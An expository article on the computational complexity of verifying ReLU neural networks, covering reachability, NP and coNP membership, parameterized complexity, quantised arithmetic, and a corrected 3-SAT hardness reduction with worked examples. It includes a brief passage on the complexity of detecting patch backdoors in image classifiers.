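# The computational complexity of verifying ReLU neural networks: hidden neurons, input dimensions and depth

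## The verification problem and the complexity classes used to measure it

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs cannot rule out every failure. An image classifier that labels ten thousand test photographs correctly may still fail on a slightly brighter copy of one of them. The demand for verification comes mostly from safety-critical uses, such as driving and medical diagnosis.

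Verifying a network requires a mathematical statement of how it should behave. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that this is nearly impossible to write for the property people want most, because anyone who could specify exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to find dogs. Other properties can be stated exactly. A classifier is robust if small changes to an image do not change its label. A lending model is fair, in one sense, if two applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. A small network can safely replace a large one if both give the same label on every input that matters.

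Much of the theory concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which are piecewise linear and can therefore be analyzed exactly. For these networks, deciding whether some input violates the property is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that no known method is fast on every network, and most experts expect that none exists. Some authors attribute this hardness to the number of hidden neurons and others to the number of input dimensions. Whether these claims conflict depends on what each author measures.

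### ReLU networks and their linear regions

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies ReLU to the result. A ReLU network arranges these neurons in layers, and each layer after the first takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs.

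Formally, a network with h hidden layers consists of matrices W₁, …, Wₕ₊₁ and vectors b₁, …, bₕ₊₁ with rational entries. On an input x, set z₀ = x and compute

zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, h,

where ReLU acts on each component separately. The output is f(x) = Wₕ₊₁ zₕ + bₕ₊₁, with no ReLU at the end.

Here is a network small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

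with both inputs between 0 and 1, so that the allowed inputs fill the unit square. Its first two terms add up to the distance between x₁ and x₂, and its last term subtracts whatever x₁ + x₂ has in excess of 1. At the point (3/4, 1/2) the three neurons receive 1/4, −1/4 and 1/4, pass on 1/4, 0 and 1/4, and the output is 0.

Five numbers describe the size of a verification question.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
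|---|---|---|
| d | number of inputs | 2 |
| m | total number of hidden neurons | 3 |
| w | width, the largest number of neurons in one hidden layer | 3 |
| h | depth, the number of hidden layers | 1 |
| N | bit length of the whole instance | 49 for the network alone |

The bit length N covers the network together with the constraints on its inputs and outputs. The figure of 49 follows the convention in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025). Under this convention, a fraction takes one bit for its sign plus the binary digits of its numerator and denominator, so 3/4 takes six bits, and each matrix entry uses one additional bit. These details hardly matter as long as N grows with the number of digits in a weight rather than with its value. For example, 2^1000 takes only about a thousand bits to write down.

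Papers count layers differently, which makes their theorems harder to compare. In Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers, because the output counts as a layer and the input does not. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, count the input as well, so their drawing of a "five-layer" network has three hidden layers. But when they write of hardness for networks with "just one layer", they mean one hidden layer. Notation also varies, since Stargalla and colleagues use d for the number of hidden layers, while most of this literature uses it for the number of inputs. Translating every statement into h, the number of hidden layers, removes the ambiguity.

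A hidden neuron is active on an input if it passes on its sum, and inactive if it outputs zero. An activation pattern specifies whether each hidden neuron is active or inactive. At (3/4, 1/2), the example network has the pattern (active, inactive, active). A network with m hidden neurons has 2^m conceivable patterns, but usually not all of them occur. In the example network, no input activates both of the first two neurons, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are never both positive.

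A neuron whose sum is exactly zero can be described as either active or inactive. Sälzer and Lange call it active in their 2022 article but called it inactive in an earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The choice affects only the count of activation patterns, and the output stays the same.

For a fixed activation pattern, the network computes an affine function, that is, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This is because each active neuron outputs a weighted sum of its own inputs plus a constant, and each inactive neuron outputs zero. For example, the points of the square with the same pattern as (3/4, 1/2) form the triangle where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1. On this triangle, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂.

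Such a triangle is a linear region, which is a full-dimensional set of inputs that share one activation pattern. "Full-dimensional" excludes sets without area. On the diagonal x₁ = x₂, for instance, the first two neurons both receive zero. If zero counts as inactive, the diagonal has activation patterns that occur nowhere else in the square, but these do not give linear regions because the diagonal has no area. The exact definition matters because the literature uses several. Stargalla and colleagues found six that are not equivalent, some based on activation patterns and some only on the function that the network computes. Their example with two inputs and six hidden neurons has seven regions if every activation pattern counts, five under the definition used here, and three if neighbouring pieces with the same affine function are merged.

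### Reachability and verification

Each constraint in a verification question is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant. For example, four linear constraints define the unit square: x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 1. A polyhedron is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

The standard example of a property in this form is that no image within distance ε of a given image is misclassified. Suppose the images have 28 by 28 grey pixels and "within distance ε" means that no pixel changes by more than ε. The network then has d = 784 inputs, and two linear inequalities per pixel, 1,568 in total, describe the allowed images. (Bollig measures distance by adding up the changes over all pixels, which linear inequalities can also express with a helper variable for each pixel.) Suppose the network scores ten classes and the highest score decides the label.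 If the correct class is 3, an image counts as misclassified when some other class j has a score at least as high, which is the linear inequality yⱼ ≥ y₃. The property holds if no allowed image satisfies this inequality for any of the nine other classes.

Each of these nine questions is an instance of the following problem.

**Reachability** is the problem of deciding, given a network f, a polyhedron P of inputs and a polyhedron B of outputs, whether f(x) lies in B for some x in P.

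If B is the set of forbidden outputs, a "yes" means that the network can produce one of them, and x is an input for which it does. Verification is the complementary problem of deciding whether no such x exists.

**Verification.** Given the same data, does f(x) lie outside B for every x in P?

The two problems are complements, so exactly one of them has the answer "yes" on every instance. Some papers describe the allowed outputs instead of the forbidden ones. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) defines verification as deciding whether f(P) ⊆ Q, where Q is a polyhedron of allowed outputs. The difference is small, because if k inequalities describe Q, an output is forbidden if it violates any of them. Verification therefore amounts to k reachability questions, each with one strict output inequality.

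For the example network, let P be the unit square. The reachability question is whether f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 3/4 at some point in the square, and the verification question is whether f(x₁, x₂) < 3/4 everywhere in it. The value 0 at (3/4, 1/2) settles neither. A single point where f is at least 3/4 would show that the answer to the reachability question is "yes", but finding points where f is below 3/4, however many, would not show that the answer is "no".

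### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the instance size, N. Its basic classes contain decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in N, such as N² or 5N³. P is the usual idealisation of "efficiently solvable", though a slightly generous one.

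A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The certificate may be very hard to find. The classic case is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula over true-or-false variables, made of clauses that each join three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes all clauses true. With v variables there are 2^v assignments to try, but if somebody hands over the right one, checking it takes a single pass through the formula. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not for "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP.)

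The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every "no" answer has a short certificate, instead of every "yes". For example, deciding whether a formula is false under all assignments is in coNP, because one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no".

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore reduces a known hard problem to it, not the reverse. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP, as 3-SAT is. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would prove that P = NP, which almost nobody expects, though nobody has disproved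 it.

Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification is its complement, and Froese, Grillo and Skutella note that a problem is coNP-complete exactly when its complement is NP-complete, so verification is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states that "verification" of a certain class of networks is NP-complete, but the problem in its proof is whether some allowed input reaches the accepting set, which is reachability. Its result therefore doesn't conflict with the coNP-completeness of verification.

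The distinction doesn't affect running time, because an algorithm that decides one problem decides the other once you flip its answer. It does affect how easily a result can be checked. Anyone who doubts a reported violation can run the network on the offending input. A report that there is no violation has no such simple check, and unless NP = coNP, no system of certificates will be short for all safe networks. Tool builders care about such certificates, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) reports that the developers of the standard file format for verification queries have already received proposals for a common certificate format.

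Hardness results describe the worst case. A solver can still finish quickly on most of the networks people train, and a hardness result does not identify the networks that are hard to verify. If verification is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, it is also NP-hard when networks may have any depth. An algorithm for the general problem also solves its special cases.

### Parameters

NP-completeness is defined in terms of N alone, which combines largely unrelated quantities. A network with five sensor values as input and thousands of neurons can have the same bit length as one with a photograph as input and a few dozen neurons. Parameterized complexity distinguishes such cases by assigning each instance a second number k, the parameter, and tracking how the running time depends on k and N separately. For verification, the natural choices for k are d, m and h. One of them can also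 be the parameter while another is held constant.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) introduces the idea with two problems about graphs, which are networks of points connected by edges. Vertex Cover is the problem of deciding whether k points can be chosen so that every edge touches at least one of them. Clique is the problem of deciding whether there are k points with an edge between every two of them. Both are NP-complete, but their difficulty differs greatly when k is small.

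An algorithm for Vertex Cover can pick any edge that the points chosen so far do not touch and try adding each of its two ends, since at least one must belong to the cover. The cover can have at most k points, so the algorithm stops after k choices. This gives at most 2^k branches with little work in each, or about 2^k · N steps in total. No comparable method is known for Clique. The obvious method, trying all groups of k points, takes roughly N^k steps.

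For k = 10 and N = 1,000, Vertex Cover takes 2^k · N steps, or about a million, and Clique takes N^k, or 10^30. At a billion steps per second, Vertex Cover takes about a millisecond and Clique some 30 trillion years. Doubling N doubles the time for Vertex Cover and multiplies the time for Clique by 1,024.

A problem with parameter k is fixed-parameter tractable, or in FPT, if some algorithm solves it in f(k) · poly(N) time, where N is the input size, f is any computable function, and poly(N) is a polynomial whose degree does not depend on k. Vertex Cover is in FPT. A problem is in XP if some algorithm solves it in N^g(k) time for some function g. Clique is in XP. Both definitions give polynomial time for each constant k, so the phrase "polynomial for a fixed number of inputs" is ambiguous. The degree may grow with k in XP but not in FPT, so "polynomial" for a problem in XP can mean N^10 or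 N^50, depending on k.

Is Clique perhaps in FPT as well, by some cleverer method? Probably not, and the evidence has the same form as the evidence that 3-SAT is not in P. Between FPT and XP lies a ladder of classes,

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP,

and theorists believe that every step of it is strict. What they have proved is that FPT and XP differ, so some step must be. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) describes W[1] as a parameterized analogue of NP, with Clique as its standard complete problem. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] reduces to it, and an FPT algorithm for a W[t]-hard problem would pull all of W[t] down into FPT.

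W[t] is defined using a problem about Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates. One is given a circuit and a number k and must decide whether setting exactly k of the inputs to true can make the output true. A gate is large if it has at least three incoming wires, and the weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. W[t] contains the problems that reduce to this circuit problem when the circuits have weft t and depth bounded by a constant.

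A reduction between parameterized problems may take f(k) · poly(N) time, but the parameter of the new instance must be bounded by a function of the old parameter alone. The standard reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover is a valid ordinary reduction but violates this condition. In a graph with n vertices, k vertices form a clique exactly when the other n − k form a vertex cover of the complementary graph, which has edges precisely where the original has none. The reduction therefore changes the parameter from k to n − k, which grows with the graph even when k is fixed. Many NP-hardness proofs fail as parameterized reductions for the same reason. If a reduction produces networks whose number of inputs grows with the instance size, it shows that verification is hard in general but leaves open how hard it is for networks with few inputs.

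Para-NP-hardness is a stronger negative result than W[t]-hardness. A parameterized problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard already at some constant value of the parameter. One example is colouring the points of a graph with k colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour, which is NP-hard for k = 3. *Parameterized Complexity of Scheduling Problems in Robotic Process Automation* (2026) notes that such a problem cannot be in XP unless P = NP. An XP algorithm for colouring would run in polynomial time at k = 3. Clique, by contrast, can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, by an algorithm whose exponent grows with k.

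### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

W[1]-hardness makes it unlikely that k can be removed from the exponent of N, but it does not rule out a running time like N^√k, which would be a great improvement on N^k. Ruling that out requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in 2^o(v) time. Here o(v) stands for any function that grows more slowly than v, such as √v. The ETH therefore rules out a running time of 2^√v, but not 1.3^v, which equals 2 to the power of a constant times v. P ≠ NP would not rule out 2^√v, because it excludes only polynomial running times and 2^√v grows faster than any polynomial.

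The ETH is unproved. If it holds, then FPT ≠ W[1], and hence P ≠ NP. It also implies concrete lower bounds through reductions. The most useful one here, which Froese and colleagues (2026) take as a starting point, is that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in a graph with n vertices in ρ(k) · n^o(k) time, for any function ρ. Under the ETH, trying every set of k vertices is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

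The constant factor in the exponent is less certain. Some researchers had also conjectured that the best possible exponent for Clique is ωk/3, where ω is the exponent of the fastest possible matrix multiplication. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing*, Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted this in 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent is slightly smaller. The new exponent is still proportional to k, so the result does not affect the ETH or the lower bounds that rest on it.

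## Why a violation can be checked quickly: membership in NP

A proof that reachability is in NP must show that every "yes" instance has a short certificate. The natural candidate is an input x that violates the property, because an algorithm can run the network on x and check the input and output constraints. Katz and colleagues made this argument in the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver.

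Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument. An input consists of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues did not bound the number of bits needed to write down an input that violates the property. If every such input had 2^N digits, no algorithm could read the certificate in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange doubted the proof but not the result, and noted that a later, extended version of the Reluplex paper has the same gap.

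Some networks have violating inputs but no rational ones, so a proof of membership in NP cannot simply assume that a violating input can be written down as fractions. For example, suppose a network has one input and one neuron that squares it, and a violation is an output of exactly 2. The only violating inputs are √2 and −√2, which are both irrational. A correct proof for ReLU networks therefore has to use some property that ReLU has and squaring lacks.

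### Guessing the activation pattern

The property is that a ReLU network is affine on all inputs that share an activation pattern. To exploit it, Sälzer and Lange first rewrite the instance as a ReLU-linear program. This is a list of constraints of two kinds: ordinary linear inequalities, and ReLU equations of the form ReLU(s) = z, where s is a weighted sum of variables plus a constant and z is a single variable. Each hidden neuron contributes one ReLU equation, each output contributes one linear equation (which is a pair of inequalities), and the constraints on inputs and outputs carry over unchanged. For the question of whether the example network reaches 3/4 on the unit square, the program is

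ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = z₁, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = z₂, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = z₃,

y = z₁ + z₂ − z₃, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, y ≥ 3/4.

The length of the program is linear in the length of the instance, and its solutions correspond to the offending inputs. Running the network on an offending input gives the values of all the other variables, and the values of x₁ and x₂ in any solution form an offending input.

The next step is to guess one bit for each hidden neuron, which specifies whether the neuron is active or inactive. ("Guess" is the usual shorthand for reading the bit from the certificate.) Linear constraints then replace each equation ReLU(s) = z:

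- if the neuron is active, s ≥ 0 and z = s;
- if the neuron is inactive, s ≤ 0 and z = 0.

No ReLU remains, so the result is a linear program (LP), a problem with linear constraints over real variables, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. Any solution of the LP also solves the ReLU-linear program, because each pair of new constraints implies the equation it replaced. Conversely, any solution of the ReLU-linear program also solves the LP whose pattern matches the signs of the sums s in that solution. If a sum is exactly zero, either replacement works, because both give z = 0.

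The example network has three hidden neurons, so it has eight patterns. For each pattern, the table gives the points of the square that satisfy the neuron constraints, the output at those points, and the largest value of that output.

| Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Points of the square | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active, inactive, active | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 1 − 2x₂ | 1 |
| active, inactive, inactive | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
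| inactive, active, active | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 1 − 2x₁ | 1 |
| inactive, active, inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ − x₁ | 1 |
| active, active, active | x₁ = x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| active, active, inactive | x₁ = x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive, inactive, active | x₁ = x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| inactive, inactive, inactive | x₁ = x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last four rows, the constraints leave only points on the diagonal, where the output is never positive. Any fixed rule for sums of zero makes two of these four patterns impossible. If zero counts as active, the first two neurons are never both inactive, and if it counts as inactive, they are never both active.

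The constraint y ≥ 3/4 rules out the last four patterns and leaves the first four feasible. For the pattern (active, inactive, active), the constraint becomes 1 − 2x₂ ≥ 3/4, so x₂ is at most 1/8, and (1, 1/8) is a solution. Running the network on this input gives 7/8 + 0 − 1/8 = 3/4, so one pattern is enough to refute the claim that f stays below 3/4 on the square. Proving that f stays below 5/4 this way would require solving all eight LPs.

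### Why the pattern is the certificate

An activation pattern has m bits, one per hidden neuron, so its length needs no separate proof. The checking algorithm doesn't need to be given an input, because it finds one by solving the LP. Sälzer and Lange conclude that guessing is needed because of the ReLU neurons, not the real-valued inputs.

The input can serve as a certificate after all, but the proof uses the pattern. In the journal version of their paper, Sälzer and Lange derive the missing bound from the standard fact that an LP with rational coefficients that has a solution also has one of polynomial bit length. Roughly, this holds because one can choose a solution that is fully determined by the constraints it satisfies with equality. Its coordinates then solve a system of linear equations, so they are ratios of determinants of the coefficients, and such determinants have polynomially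 many bits. Applying this fact to the LP for a suitable pattern shows that every "yes" instance has a short offending input. Guessing the input and running the network is therefore a valid method for ReLU networks, as Katz and colleagues had assumed.

### Trying every pattern

The proof becomes an algorithm if we replace the guess with a loop over all 2^m patterns. The algorithm solves the LP for each pattern and answers "yes" if any LP has a solution, which takes 2^m · poly(N) time. Three hidden neurons require 8 LPs, twenty require about a million, and 300 require about 2 · 10^90. Solvers that split on neurons search the same set of patterns but try to discard many of them at once.

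Sälzer and Lange state the corollary that reachability is solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons. The running time implies a stronger result: reachability is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of hidden neurons, because m does not appear in the exponent of N. This holds even when the network has many inputs and its weights have many digits.

The method also works for other piecewise linear activation functions. If each function has at most k linear pieces, the certificate lists one piece per neuron, and the loop solves at most k^m LPs. Sälzer and Lange add that reachability is NP-complete for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, because their convolution and pooling layers are also piecewise linear. For example, a pooling layer may take the maximum of several numbers, and Bollig computes the maximum of two numbers with three ReLU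 neurons, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

A second proof of membership uses mixed-integer linear programs, which are LPs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Deciding whether such a program has a solution is NP-complete, and a variable restricted to 0 and 1 can record whether a neuron is active. Unlike the proof by activation patterns, this translation needs limits on the sum each neuron receives. Sälzer and Lange point out that such limits exist in general only if the constraints bound every input. In the example, the constraints do bound every input, and all three sums lie between −1 and 1.

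### Strict inequalities and combined conditions

LPs allow ≤ and = but not the strict inequalities that arise when a verification question describes the allowed outputs. The difference matters for the example network. Its largest output on the square is exactly 1, so its output can satisfy y ≥ 1 but not y > 1.

Sälzer and Lange handle strict inequalities with an extra variable t. The test for y > 1 replaces this inequality with y ≥ 1 − t and minimises t. The strict inequality has a solution exactly when t can be negative. For the example network the minimum is 0, so no input gives y > 1. The same test for y > 3/4 gives a minimum of −1/4, so some input gives y > 3/4.

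They introduce a separate variable for each strict inequality. When there are several strict inequalities, using a single variable t for all of them is safer, because minimising the sum of separate variables can push one far below zero and leave another at zero, even though a solution exists that makes both negative.

The problem stays in NP when conditions also use "or" and "not". For an "or", the certificate includes which alternative holds. We can move a "not" inward until it applies only to single inequalities, where "not x ≤ 2", for example, becomes x > 2. We can therefore check the ten-class image classifier with one reachability question instead of nine, by asking whether any other class scores at least as high as class 3.

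A question about two networks needs a pattern for each. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a network still assigns the same labels after pruning, which removes some of its weights or neurons. It proves that finding an input on which two ReLU networks disagree is NP-complete, so deciding whether they always agree is coNP-complete. The proof required a version of reachability in which every inequality is strict, which the paper also proves NP-complete.

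### When unknowns multiply

With polynomial activation functions, the constraints are no longer linear, and the relevant class is ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger.

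In *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2023) showed that reachability is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation function and ∃ℝ-hard for the exponential function and various sigmoidal (S-shaped) functions. In *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) accordingly list neural network reachability as a problem whose complexity depends on the activation function.

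Guessing the input and running the network proves membership in ∃ℝ, at least for polynomial activation functions. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) explains this using a result of Erickson and colleagues that a problem is in ∃ℝ exactly when every "yes" instance has a certificate, possibly containing real numbers, that an idealised computer can check in polynomial time. This computer stores real numbers exactly and performs each arithmetic operation on them in one step, so √2 is an acceptable certificate for the squaring network. But it cannot evaluate the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so membership in ∃ℝ is unclear for networks that use it.

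Verifying ReLU networks also leads to ∃ℝ if the weights are unknown, as when one asks whether faults in the memory that stores them could cause a forbidden output. A weight multiplies the output of a neuron, so if both are unknown, the constraint contains a product of two variables. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that this version is ∃ℝ-complete even if every neuron just passes on its sum, although reachability for such networks is a single LP when the weights are known. Restricting each weight to a very narrow interval does not make the problem easier. The hardness proof requires networks that use the same stored weight in two places, as convolutional layers do, and the complexity is open if each weight appears only once.

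These results have had little outside scrutiny. The preprint is dated 25 September 2026, and Wurm says that a language model helped draft some of its arguments but that he checked every proof.

### Questions that mix "there is" and "for all"

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether there is an input with some property. Detecting a backdoor is more complicated. In the standard attack, a small patch of fixed pixel values makes a classifier output the attacker's label whatever the rest of the image shows. The problem is to decide whether there is a patch such that, for every image carrying it, the network outputs that label. A patch alone is not an adequate certificate, because checking it means solving a verification problem.

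Sälzer and Lange left such questions open in 2022. Wurm answers them in part with a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem places statements built from linear inequalities and quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and coNP on its first level. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" moves a statement up one level. The theorem applies to ReLU networks because a network can be expressed as linear inequalities combined with "and" and "or", in a formula whose length is linear in the network's size. Reachability is in NP because it can be stated with a single "there is".

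Backdoor detection is in Σ₂ᴾ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm proves it Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the pixels of the patch take values from a finite set. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no method can detect every such backdoor with polynomially many calls to an ordinary verifier. For patches with arbitrary real values, he proves membership in Σ₂ᴾ but leaves hardness open. His reduction does not carry over to this case because it represents "true" and "false" by 1 and 0, and a pixel value of 1/2 would make a statement and its negation both count as false.

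### Machine arithmetic and feedback loops

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits, so a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic may fail for the rounded network. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines how rounding affects the complexity. If the weights are in the machine's number format, each input coordinate has no more bits than the format allows, so guessing an input and running the network directly proves membership in NP. This also works for bit-vector specifications, which constrain individual bits of the inputs and outputs and can describe sets that linear inequalities cannot.

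However, an input can be exponentially longer than the instance if the instance consists of a network with rational weights and a separate number format. Writing down a format width of one million takes only 20 bits, but each coordinate of an input in that format has a million bits. Alsmann and colleagues give the following classification.

| Network and number format | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
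|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, separate floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, any separate floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, with no limit on time. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with exponentially long certificates. Henzinger and colleagues (2020) proved the PSPACE-hardness in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* and concluded that rounded networks are harder to verify than idealised ones. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the bit-vector specifications instead. According to their table, though, these specifications raise the complexity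 only in combination with a separate number format.

The proof of membership in PSPACE uses an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs bit by bit, starting with the least significant. The automaton guesses the activation pattern at the start and then stores little more than its position and the carries from the sums. This fits in polynomial memory even if there are exponentially many bits to read. Adding floating-point numbers with different exponents first requires shifting one of them, and with large exponents the automaton would have to store too many bits, so the last row has no exact classification.

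The proof that linear specifications with a separate format are NP-complete is weaker. It assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time, but 1/3 rounded to a million binary places has about a million digits. It also derives its bound on the length of the input from LPs over exact numbers, whose solutions may violate the constraints after rounding.

Running a network in a loop can make reachability undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves this for ReLU networks that act as controllers, where the question is whether the system ever reaches a target set. The result holds even if each output becomes the next input, all weights are integers, and there is only one starting point. Three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough for undecidability, and so is a single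 hidden layer if the number of inputs and outputs is unrestricted. For a fixed number of steps, one can stack one copy of the network per step into a single ReLU network and apply the NP proof. This doesn't work without a limit on the number of steps, because the activation pattern then has no maximum length.

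## Why finding a violation is NP-hard: writing a logic formula as a network

NP-completeness also requires NP-hardness, which a reduction from 3-SAT can prove. The reduction must turn every formula into a network with input and output constraints, so that some allowed input meets the output constraints exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true. This is possible because ReLU neurons can evaluate formulas. The inputs represent truth values and the output counts the true clauses, so the output equals the total number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

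Katz and colleagues published a reduction of this kind in 2017, but it contained an error, which Sälzer and Lange found and repaired. Their example is the formula

(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₁) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It has four variables and three clauses. The first clause names X₁ twice, only to fill its three places.

### From clauses to neurons

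The network has one input xᵢ for each variable Xᵢ, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The negation of Xᵢ is then 1 − xᵢ. If the three parts of a clause have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the value of the clause is

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three values are 0, the neuron receives 1 and the clause gets the value 0. If at least one is 1, the neuron receives zero or a negative number, and the clause gets the value 1. The ReLU caps each clause's value at 1. Without the cap, the value would be the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃, which counts how many of the three are true, and a clause with three true parts could make up for two false clauses elsewhere.

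Negation needs no neuron of its own, because the weights and the bias of the clause neuron can absorb it. In the second clause, for instance, 1 − (1 − x₀) − x₁ − (1 − x₂) simplifies to x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding up the three clauses gives

y = 3 − ReLU(1 − x₀ − 2x₁) − ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

At (1, 0, 0, 0), all three neurons output zero, so y = 3, and making only X₀ true satisfies the formula. At (1, 0, 1, 0), the second neuron outputs 1, so y = 2, and the second clause is false. Of the sixteen assignments, the first clause rules out four and the other two clauses rule out two each, with no overlap. The remaining eight give y = 3.

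### Inputs between 0 and 1

The inputs of a network are real numbers, but the construction so far works only when they are 0 or 1. If every input is 1/2, all variables and their negations have the value 1/2, so each clause neuron receives 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 and outputs zero. These zeros indicate that all clauses are true, whatever the formula. This happens even for the formula made of all eight clauses that contain each of three variables or its negation, which is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes one of the clauses false.

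Linear inequalities joined only by "and" cannot exclude such fractions. If a set defined this way contains two points, it also contains the line segment between them, so a set that allows both 0 and 1 also allows 1/2. Bollig starts with the condition "xᵢ = 0 or xᵢ = 1", which excludes the fractions but leaves part of the difficulty in the constraints rather than in the network. A hardness proof for constraints joined only by "and" needs a network that detects fractional inputs.

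Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork, or gadget, to each input for this purpose. With a small constant ε, it computes

z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1).

They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, the output z lies between 0 and ε exactly when x is within ε of 0 or of 1. Their reduction therefore required 0 ≤ z ≤ ε for every input, and replaced y = 3 with the looser condition 3(1 − ε) ≤ y ≤ 3 to allow for the remaining imprecision.

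Sälzer and Lange refute the claim with x = 2ε. If ε is less than 1/3, this input is farther than ε from both 0 and 1. The first neuron receives ε − 2ε = −ε and the second receives 3ε − 1, which is also negative, so z = 0 and the gadget accepts the input. For any ε up to 1/2, z lies between 0 and ε for every x between 0 and 1, so the requirement excludes none of these inputs. The point with all inputs at 1/2 therefore passes every test, and the reduction classifies every formula as satisfiable.

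The repaired gadget computes

z = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

and the reduction requires z = 0. At most one of the two neurons is active, and together they output the distance between x and 1/2. So z is zero exactly when this distance is 1/2, which leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. Between these two points z is negative, and outside them it is positive. The gadget therefore works for every real x, and the inputs need no constraints at all.

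| Input x | Original gadget with ε = 1/10 | Repaired gadget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 0 | −1/5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 4/5 | 0 | −1/5 |
| 1 | 1/10 | 0 |

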